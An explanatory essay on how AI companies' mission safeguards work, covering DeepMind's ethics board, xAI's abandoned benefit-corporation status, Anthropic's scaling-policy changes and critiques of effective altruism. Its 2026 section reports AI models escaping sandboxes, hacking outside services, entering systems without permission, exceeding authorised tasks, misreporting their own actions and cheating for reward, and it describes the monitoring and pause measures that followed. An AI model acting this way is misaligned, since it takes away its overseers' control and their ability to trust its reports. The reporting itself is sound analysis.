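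Five years later, The Economist's magazine *1843* described something more ambitious. According to 9to5Google, which summarised the article, Google and DeepMind had signed a contract before the sale called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Futurism, summarising the same article, adds that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. (Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and runs it.)

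If those accounts are right, the founders had won a strong right on paper. But it would have covered only AGI, so somebody would have had to decide when DeepMind had built it, and Google would have kept any product that fell just short. And a board controlled by DeepMind's founders would have restrained Google but not the founders.

The right also depended on who could enforce the contract. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, Google could in principle have changed the terms after the sale by having DeepMind, by then its subsidiary, agree to them. If the founders had personally signed, or an independent charity had, Google would have needed their consent too. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell who signed it.

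They know little about the board's meetings either. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well", but called it internal and its discussions confidential. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and what it discussed, but by January 2017 this was the only on-the-record answer it had received. Later accounts, including Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), say Musk took part in a 2015 meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI that December, which gave him a conflict of interest.

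Because the membership of DeepMind's ethics board was secret, nobody outside would have known if its members had resigned. The board therefore lacked the main form of leverage that such bodies have. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything. Its members can resign, however, and so alert the public that something is wrong. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, did so after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

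### The attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders later sought to change the company's legal form, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Olson reported the end of the talks in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

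*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the options under negotiation included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. The two would have given DeepMind different powers to refuse. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the negotiations.

In a partial spin-out, DeepMind would have become a separate company, with Alphabet keeping some of the shares. DeepMind's power to refuse requests would then have depended mostly on who elected its directors. If Alphabet had kept 60% of ordinary voting shares, it could still have chosen the whole board, and the change would have been largely nominal. With 40%, it would have needed other shareholders' votes. DeepMind's directors could then have declined to license a model for surveillance, for example, or held one back for more testing, and Alphabet would have had to negotiate like any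 other customer. But the directors would still have owed their duties to a company with shareholders, and other investors might have wanted the licence fee as much as Alphabet did.

A nonprofit structure would have gone further. In Britain, many nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders, so nobody can buy them on the stock market or expect a dividend. Their members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and normally choose its directors. DeepMind in this form could have refused to sell a system to anyone, including Google, if its directors thought the sale would harm the public. But its members would have held the power that shareholders hold in other companies, so much would have depended on who they were. If Alphabet had been one of two members, for example, it could have blocked any decision that required both to agree.

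Either plan would also have needed rules for what DeepMind had already made. An independent DeepMind with no rights to its own code would have had little power to refuse Google. If it had licensed everything to Google in advance in exchange for funding, it could have been independent and still had no say over how Google used its work.

### Why Google could say no

Neither plan could go ahead unless Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, gave up shares or transferred assets. DeepMind's managers could ask for this but not force it. English company law also lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the company has promised that director, so a sole owner can win a dispute with the board by replacing its directors.

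DeepMind could have stayed independent in 2014, but Google offered computing power and a steady flow of cash, as 9to5Google explains. DeepMind would still have needed both after a spin-out. If an independent DeepMind had needed $1 billion of computing a year and Google had supplied it, its directors would have had the right to refuse Google's requests, but also a strong reason not to refuse just before the next year's contract.

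The founders had some leverage because Google had bought the laboratory largely for its people. But researchers who left would have had to leave the code and computers behind. OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft in November 2023, but DeepMind's staff would have had to find a similar backer. That backer would most likely have been another large technology company, which would have put them under the kind of control they were objecting to.

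Alphabet also had defensible reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind at the market price and paid for its research for seven years. Its directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving away control of one of the world's leading AI laboratories. It was also unclear whether independence would have made DeepMind safer. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit but depended on Microsoft by 2021, and a small group of founders who answer to nobody can make mistakes as an owner can.

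When Hassabis announced the end of the talks, he said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This is hard to reconcile with the board that *1843* had described two years earlier, which the founders were supposed to control. The two may have been different boards, Google may have changed the arrangement, or the magazine's sources may have overstated what DeepMind had won. Whichever explanation is right, Google's managers would now be reviewing work that Google wanted to use.

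In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis, who had failed to separate DeepMind from Google, gained influence inside the company as head of the combined unit. The merger also made a future separation harder, because the two groups' staff and software now belonged to one organisation.

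Google DeepMind now has two main review bodies, both led by company insiders. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles and advises research and product teams, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025).

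Internal review can still matter. An earlier DeepMind committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett and colleagues. Insiders understand the technology and hear about projects early. But Google can reorganise its own committees, and in 2019 it also shut down an external AI advisory council a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of the members.

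### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk had no owner to negotiate with when he founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023. He was its only director, and his personal money manager, Jared Birchall, was its secretary. According to Fan and Nguyen, Musk wanted an alternative to large technology companies that he believed put profit ahead of safety. xAI's stated mission was to advance humanity's understanding of the universe.

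A Nevada benefit corporation is similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that xAI committed to creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording comes from Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations*, which gives every benefit corporation in the state the same general purpose, and not from Musk. A company may add a more specific benefit, such as the advancement of knowledge, and may state that this benefit takes priority. Otherwise, the directors must consider employees, customers, society and the environment as well as shareholders, and, as in Delaware, they decide how much weight to give each.

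The law put very little pressure on Musk. Directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty here either, and they are not personally liable for damages if the company fails to create the benefit. The statute seems to require less than the yearly outside assessment that The Decoder described. An independent body must develop the standard that the company uses, but the company's own board, which at xAI was Musk alone, prepares the annual report.

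xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024. CNBC found the change in Nevada's public records and reported it in August 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Hardly anyone had noticed before then. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form, and Fan and Nguyen analysed it as a benefit corporation in an article published that spring.

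The change looks inconsistent because Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. A defender could answer that OpenAI had accepted donations as a charity, while xAI had only taken money from investors who hoped for a return. That legal distinction is fair, but it does less to explain why someone who thought profit was distorting AI development would drop his own company's formal commitment to goals other than profit.

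### Who had to agree, and who could object

A Nevada company leaves the regime by deleting one statement from its articles of incorporation. Shareholders must approve the deletion by at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, voting separately, including those whose shares normally carry no vote.

This protects small investors more than it might seem. Suppose a company has 90 million common shares, nearly all held by its founder, and 10 million preferred shares held by outside investors. The founder can win the common shareholders' vote alone, but also needs the votes of about 6.7 million preferred shares. Investors holding just over 3.3 million preferred shares, about a thirtieth of all shares, can therefore block the change.

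At xAI, the newest investors had that power only if the company issued their shares before it changed its status. In that case, the holders of at least two-thirds of their series must have agreed to the change. If xAI changed its status first, they had no vote and were buying into an ordinary corporation. The company announced the $6 billion funding round on 26 May 2024 at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion, so the investors were buying a quarter of the company. Many of xAI's backers had invested in Musk's other companies and were unlikely to fight him over a commitment that could only lower their returns.

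When an ordinary company becomes a benefit corporation, the statute also lets a shareholder who objects make the company buy back her shares at market value. The section on ending that status contains no such right, so an investor who had chosen xAI for its public purpose could vote no and, if she lost, keep her shares or look for a buyer.

xAI needed only a shareholder vote and a filing to make the change, and nobody else had a formal say. Nevada law provides for a special lawsuit against a company that neglects its public benefit or fails to publish its annual report, but benefit corporation laws generally allow only shareholders, directors and the company itself to bring such suits. Two of those three were Musk or under his control. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, could not sue as beneficiaries, and no attorney general had to review the change, because xAI held no charitable assets. OpenAI,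 by contrast, had to negotiate its restructuring with two states for more than a year.

Once its benefit corporation status ended, xAI no longer had to weigh other people's interests when making deals. In March 2025 it bought X, Musk's social network, in a stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk was on both sides of the deal. Fan and Nguyen worried that it might be unfair to one company's shareholders, and that xAI might train its models on X users' data without their consent. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, Musk, as a director, would have had to consider the effect on customers and society, but he could still have gone ahead.

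SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation and the deal had ended that status, each class of its shareholders would have had to approve it by a two-thirds vote. Restoring the status afterwards would have provided little check, because a wholly owned subsidiary's only shareholder is its parent.

### Where the safeguard would have had to come from

Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders wanted to limit what their owner could do, but Alphabet rejected the limit. At xAI, Musk accepted a limit on himself but kept the power to remove it with his investors' agreement, and he later removed it. As far as outsiders can tell, neither company gave an independent body a right that the owner could not take away.

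DeepMind and xAI each had a moment when they could have adopted binding mission safeguards. DeepMind's founders had the most leverage in January 2014, when Facebook also wanted the company and Google did not yet own it. They could have asked for a special share, held by an independent trust, with a veto over certain uses of the technology. Google might have refused and bought something else. After the sale, the founders could only ask Google to give up some of the control it had already bought.

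Musk could have protected xAI's benefit corporation status while giving up little. Nevada law gives every class of stock its own vote on ending that status, so xAI could have created a class with a single share and issued it to a charity or a trust. Even if the share carried no dividends and no vote for directors, its holder could have blocked the May 2024 change by voting no.

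## Training pauses and withheld releases in 2026, and who decided them

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The new version of the policy lets the company go ahead in some cases where rivals would do so anyway. Within months, though, Anthropic and OpenAI had both halted some of their most advanced training, and OpenAI had held back a model it had planned to release in October. Managers explained these decisions in public, but little is known about what the bodies responsible for protecting the companies' missions did.

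### What Anthropic stopped promising

The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which developers acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

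This argument holds only if a pause's indirect harm exceeds its direct benefit. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 4%. If the careful developer stops, it removes its own 1%, so overall risk rises only if stopping also raises the rival's risk by more than one percentage point. That could happen, perhaps because the rival wins the careful developer's customers or because nobody discovers a safeguard that both would have used. But the effect is very hard to measure, and the developer making the estimate earns more if it doesn't stop.

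Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a pledge to pause would set Anthropic back the most.

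Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. But both must approve the assessment, called a Risk Report, when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. This requirement adds to the power of the trustees, who otherwise have no vote on training or releases, and it covers the argument that a company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to misuse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Risk Reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the whole industry's risk unacceptable, even if it continues its own work.

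However, the trustees might not vote on a model until customers had used it for weeks, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. Their vote also depends on a voluntary policy that the board can change after consulting them. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board seven weeks after the February change. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions, three of them made after the appointees first gained that majority.

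### What the companies stopped

The training that both companies stopped was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. This makes models more persistent, which makes them more useful but may also lead them to work around barriers they should respect.

| What stopped | Disclosed | How long it lasted | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
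| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 18 August | Two weeks | Sam Altman and a company post |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Several weeks, and longer for some | A company post |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Late September | 11 days, until 1 October | Company statements |
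| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No new date given at the time | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which, according to Fortune (2026), its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its risk rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down. Altman said that progress had sped up and that OpenAI was keeping a commitment to step in when its models' abilities outran its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

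OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The hypothetical company in the earlier example gave up $2 billion by testing a model for six months. At that rate, a two-week delay would cost about $150 million.

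Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission, after an outside tester's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic responded by pausing its higher-risk training environments, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026), so it had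 less reason to fear looking weaker than OpenAI.

Anthropic had already slowed down in the spring, before it knew of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Some had let models earn rewards by cheating. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This was a clearer commercial sacrifice than the summer pause, because customers notice missing features. But Anthropic also wanted to protect its models from theft, as any company would.

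On 20 September OpenAI stopped training again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to look for ways out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and they had not verified the company's repairs.

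OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while that pause was still in force. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model misreported what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

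This decision probably cost OpenAI more than either training pause because OpenAI gave up a product it had already scheduled, though customers still had the previous Astra, which was less than a month old. Nobody has shown how much of OpenAI's November revenue shortfall, if any, resulted from withholding the model.

Meta, which has no mission-driven board, also delayed one of its Muse models in 2026, so a developer evidently doesn't need such a board to hold a model back.

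### What part the mission bodies played

OpenAI's post on the August pause doesn't mention its board, the Safety and Security Committee or the OpenAI Foundation. *Path to Astra* (2026), the post in which OpenAI declared the model safe enough to release, doesn't mention them either. Anthropic's August post doesn't mention its board or the Trust. The Straits Times and The Tribune attribute the September pause to OpenAI without naming who ordered it. Jain explained why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't mean Jain alone made the decision.

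This silence is very weak evidence of what happened. In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. OpenAI has said company leaders will brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so its members should at least have heard about Astra. But the public record would probably look the same whether the committee had demanded the August pause, approved it or only learned of it.

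The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, the committee had less expert help just as the risks were growing.

Anthropic's rules require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share each Risk Report promptly with the board and the Trust. Anthropic produced a report in August, so if it followed the rule, the trustees received a formal account of the company's risks that summer. They may also have discussed the pause, but the rule gave them no vote on it.

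Some decisions now have to be made faster than a board can act. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A committee of part-time directors can still help set a rule like this and check that staff follow it.

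Managers publicly supported all of these decisions, so none of them tested the powers that distinguish a mission body from an ordinary one. Those powers would be tested if managers wanted to release a profitable model and the committee or the Trust's directors refused. The committee may already have had some influence without using its powers. If managers expected it to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, they had a reason to withhold the model first, but only people inside OpenAI could confirm this.

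### Other reasons to stop

Even a board that cared only about profit would probably have approved a pause of a few weeks in training models that had broken into other people's computers. Unauthorised access can lead to prosecution and lawsuits, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Its agents had accessed government websites, and an experimental model had got into an Australian health database.

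Legal exposure explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI based it on the model's behaviour in internal tests. Customers' needs might explain more of it. A business can't safely delegate work to a model that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix the fault before selling the model. But a company thinking only of sales might still have released it with a warning.

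The timing also fits the explanation that OpenAI was responding to government pressure. The day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. The industry was then under pressure to answer for how its models could be abused, so the announcement may have helped Altman at the meeting. But OpenAI's developer conference was the same day as the meeting, which made it an awkward time to have no new model to offer.

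A shortage of computing power could have lowered the financial cost of pausing, because chips that are not training a new model may be able to serve paying customers instead. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Such a shortage might have mattered in September, but it can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra's release.

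Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, thought OpenAI was right to take more time over GPT-6.1 Astra. In a radio interview published by WBOI as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said developers had no settled science of how to build such systems safely and were improvising. She doubted that the public could rely on any of them to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

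### The staff letters of 2023 and 2026

Pressure from employees may also have contributed. In July 2026, AI company employees issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a call for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, apparently referring to this letter. Resignations and public warnings from former researchers followed at several points that summer, and according to Siddiqui, they helped push OpenAI towards caution.

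In the 2026 letter, as Anthropic describes it, employees asked for more restraint in the industry. OpenAI staff had pushed in the opposite direction in their letter of November 2023, which helped to bring Altman back. Employees therefore don't always side with growth, and a committee that wanted to delay a model might now have support from some of the people who built it.

Employees may not be as united this time, though. In 2023 they wanted something the board could grant within a day, and they had another employer waiting. Coordinated pacing needs agreement from rival companies and probably governments. It would also set each signer's employer back less than pausing alone, because its rivals would slow down too. An employee could therefore sign the letter and still object if her company stopped alone and her shares fell.

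Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective". Competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their products, so a joint delay might need government permission to be lawful. It would also need to be verifiable because a company can resume training without telling anyone, as OpenAI did for three weeks in October.

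## Political and scholarly criticism of effective altruism's influence

Critics outside effective altruism have objected mostly to its money and contacts, and much less to the votes its members cast on company boards. Scholars argue that its donors drew AI research towards distant catastrophes and away from the harm AI already does. Critics in Washington complain that those donors, and later Anthropic, gained too much influence over policy. Many commentators also object to any small, like-minded group holding power over AI, whatever its aims. The critics can show that people linked to the movement reached positions where they could influence decisions, but they have found much less evidence that decisions changed as a result.

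### The TESCREAL critique

A month after FTX collapsed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in AI, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement was driving the field's research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Critics like her want more attention to harms such as biased automated decisions, and to the poorly paid workers who label training data, some of it disturbing.

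In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, extended the argument in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Their paper is about "TESCREAL", Torres's acronym for seven overlapping beliefs and communities: transhumanism (enhancing human abilities with technology), extropianism (settling space and creating new kinds of mind), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman AI fairly soon), cosmism (much the same as extropianism), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

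According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres investigated which ideas motivate the race to build AGI by studying writings by its leading figures, press investigations of the money and projects connecting their organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They trace the seven TESCREAL ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, and argue that prejudice and a preoccupation with IQ survive among the ideologies' followers. *The TESCREAL Bundle* by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, concludes that the people building AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of safety helps them evade accountability.

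Gebru and Torres's most practical argument, which doesn't depend on this history, is that systems meant to do everything are inherently unsafe because nobody can list all their uses and so nobody can design an adequate test for them. They conclude that developers should instead build tools with a defined purpose, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, which an engineer can test on scans whose diagnosis doctors already know.

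In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres argued that profit can't explain why the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies, though Torres accepts that it explains why Google and Microsoft put billions of dollars into AI. According to Torres, the founders started their companies because they already believed that superhuman AI would bring either paradise or extinction.

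The fullest reply is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to the movement. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both expect AI to transform the world. However, Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space or replace humanity.

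Brennan also thinks the underlying dispute is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who accepts that figure and gives great weight to future generations should care more about the climate than most people do. Longtermists rank AI higher because they think it is more likely to kill everyone, and someone who disagrees can reject their priorities without rejecting their ethics.

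This answers the charge of fanaticism better than the charge of influence, since donors can distort a field while holding respectable views. But the TESCREAL label is too broad to show influence by effective altruists specifically. Gebru and Torres apply it to Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, but also to Altman, Musk and Andreessen. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, people on both sides would have fitted the label, so it can't explain why either side acted as it did. Torres also acknowledges that many employees of AI companies reject these beliefs or don't know how close their own views are to them.

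### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), published in the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton examined a narrower group, the AI safety community. They studied how it forms and sustains itself by analysing its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

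They concluded that the community recruits people and produces knowledge through the same channels, and that each reinforces the other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the movement's forums. Her friends, employer and reading may all support the same view of AI. As people like her move into companies, universities and policy organisations, that view can come to look like the field's consensus.

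Ahmed began her study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was arriving. She told Hendrix that some professors used FTX Future Fund grants to buy time off from teaching without asking what the funder wanted to promote. She had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If readers don't know who funded a report, they can't take the funder's views into account. When someone at a presentation of the study asked whether the community had disclosure rules like those for industry-funded tobacco research, Ahmed said she had found the opposite.

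The study explains well how a community can spread a view without anyone giving orders. It can't show how much more insular AI safety is than other fields, because Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, out of their detailed analysis. The special issue was itself somewhat inward-looking, since its authors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, defended this by saying earlier reviewers had pressed several authors not to write about power. Some people who take extreme risks seriously agree with part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths.

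It is harder to establish how far the donors diverted resources from present harms. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work starting from the promise of AGI gets far more money than work on everyday social harms. But Moskovitz's grants didn't come out of a budget for studying bias, and without AI safety he might have funded more malaria nets instead. The tradeoff is more direct for researchers' time, because a graduate student who writes a thesis on rogue AI can't also write one on automated hiring. Attention is limited too. Philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and Ahmed estimates that people from AI safety have filled about a fifth of TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

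Lawmakers have even less time than editors. Senator Chuck Schumer reportedly asked participants at one of his 2023 AI forums to estimate the probability that AI would cause doom. Ahmed would have preferred Congress to work on problems that already have proposed solutions it could test.

Work on AI's current harms need not conflict with work on its long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but rejects an exclusive focus on AGI while highly capable existing models need regulation. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a definition under which any project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, a study of biased medical software would belong to the same field as one on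 stopping a model from copying itself. Funders would still have to choose between them, but could no longer dismiss either on the grounds that it isn't AI safety.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and fellows worked for his three main allies on it, senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the defence, homeland security and state departments.

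The fellows in Congress came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A Horizon co-founder and a senior director had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the same donors had financed.

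A senator who knows little about AI may rely heavily on the one person in the office who understands it. If a donor with strong views on AI law pays that person's salary, the senator may hear only one side of an argument without realising it. Moskovitz and Tuna also had a financial interest, since in 2023 they still held their stake in Anthropic personally. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would lead Congress to worry about the far future and neglect rules that would restrict companies sooner.

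Federal law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". It says it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays that oppose heavy regulation or dispute apocalyptic arguments about AI. Congress needs technical staff, and without Horizon it might depend more on experts from the companies it is trying to regulate.

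These replies don't remove the whole problem. A fellowship can attract people who share its founders' concerns without asking about them. Fellows also tend to stay in policy work. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser that recommends giving to Horizon, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme went on to work in policy or public service. Supporters take this as a sign of success, while critics take it as proof that the donors' influence continues after their funding ends.

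Export controls on advanced chips are the best available test of the fellows' influence on policy. Many effective altruists favour them to limit China's access to powerful AI. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

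Banks, an outspoken critic of China, had his own reasons, and national security hawks wanted such controls whatever effective altruists thought. The chipmaker Nvidia fought the bill, which fits poorly with Stretton's description of the fellows as the AI industry's staffers in Congress. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill that December.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had just published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, and Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

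Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with annual sales of $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance. A company with sales of $7 billion, about Anthropic's annual rate at the time, would spend less than a thousandth. The larger company could sincerely fear AI and still gain from the law, because it would burden smaller competitors more heavily.

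Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, a safety-disclosure law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but did not want to wait for Congress.

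The exemption is good evidence against the claim about start-ups, but weaker evidence against a suspicion about Anthropic's larger rivals, because a company that already publishes safety reports can comply more cheaply than one that doesn't. Still, antagonising the White House is an unlikely way to capture a regulator, particularly for a company that sells to the federal government. Sacks also had an interest in the matter, because he co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

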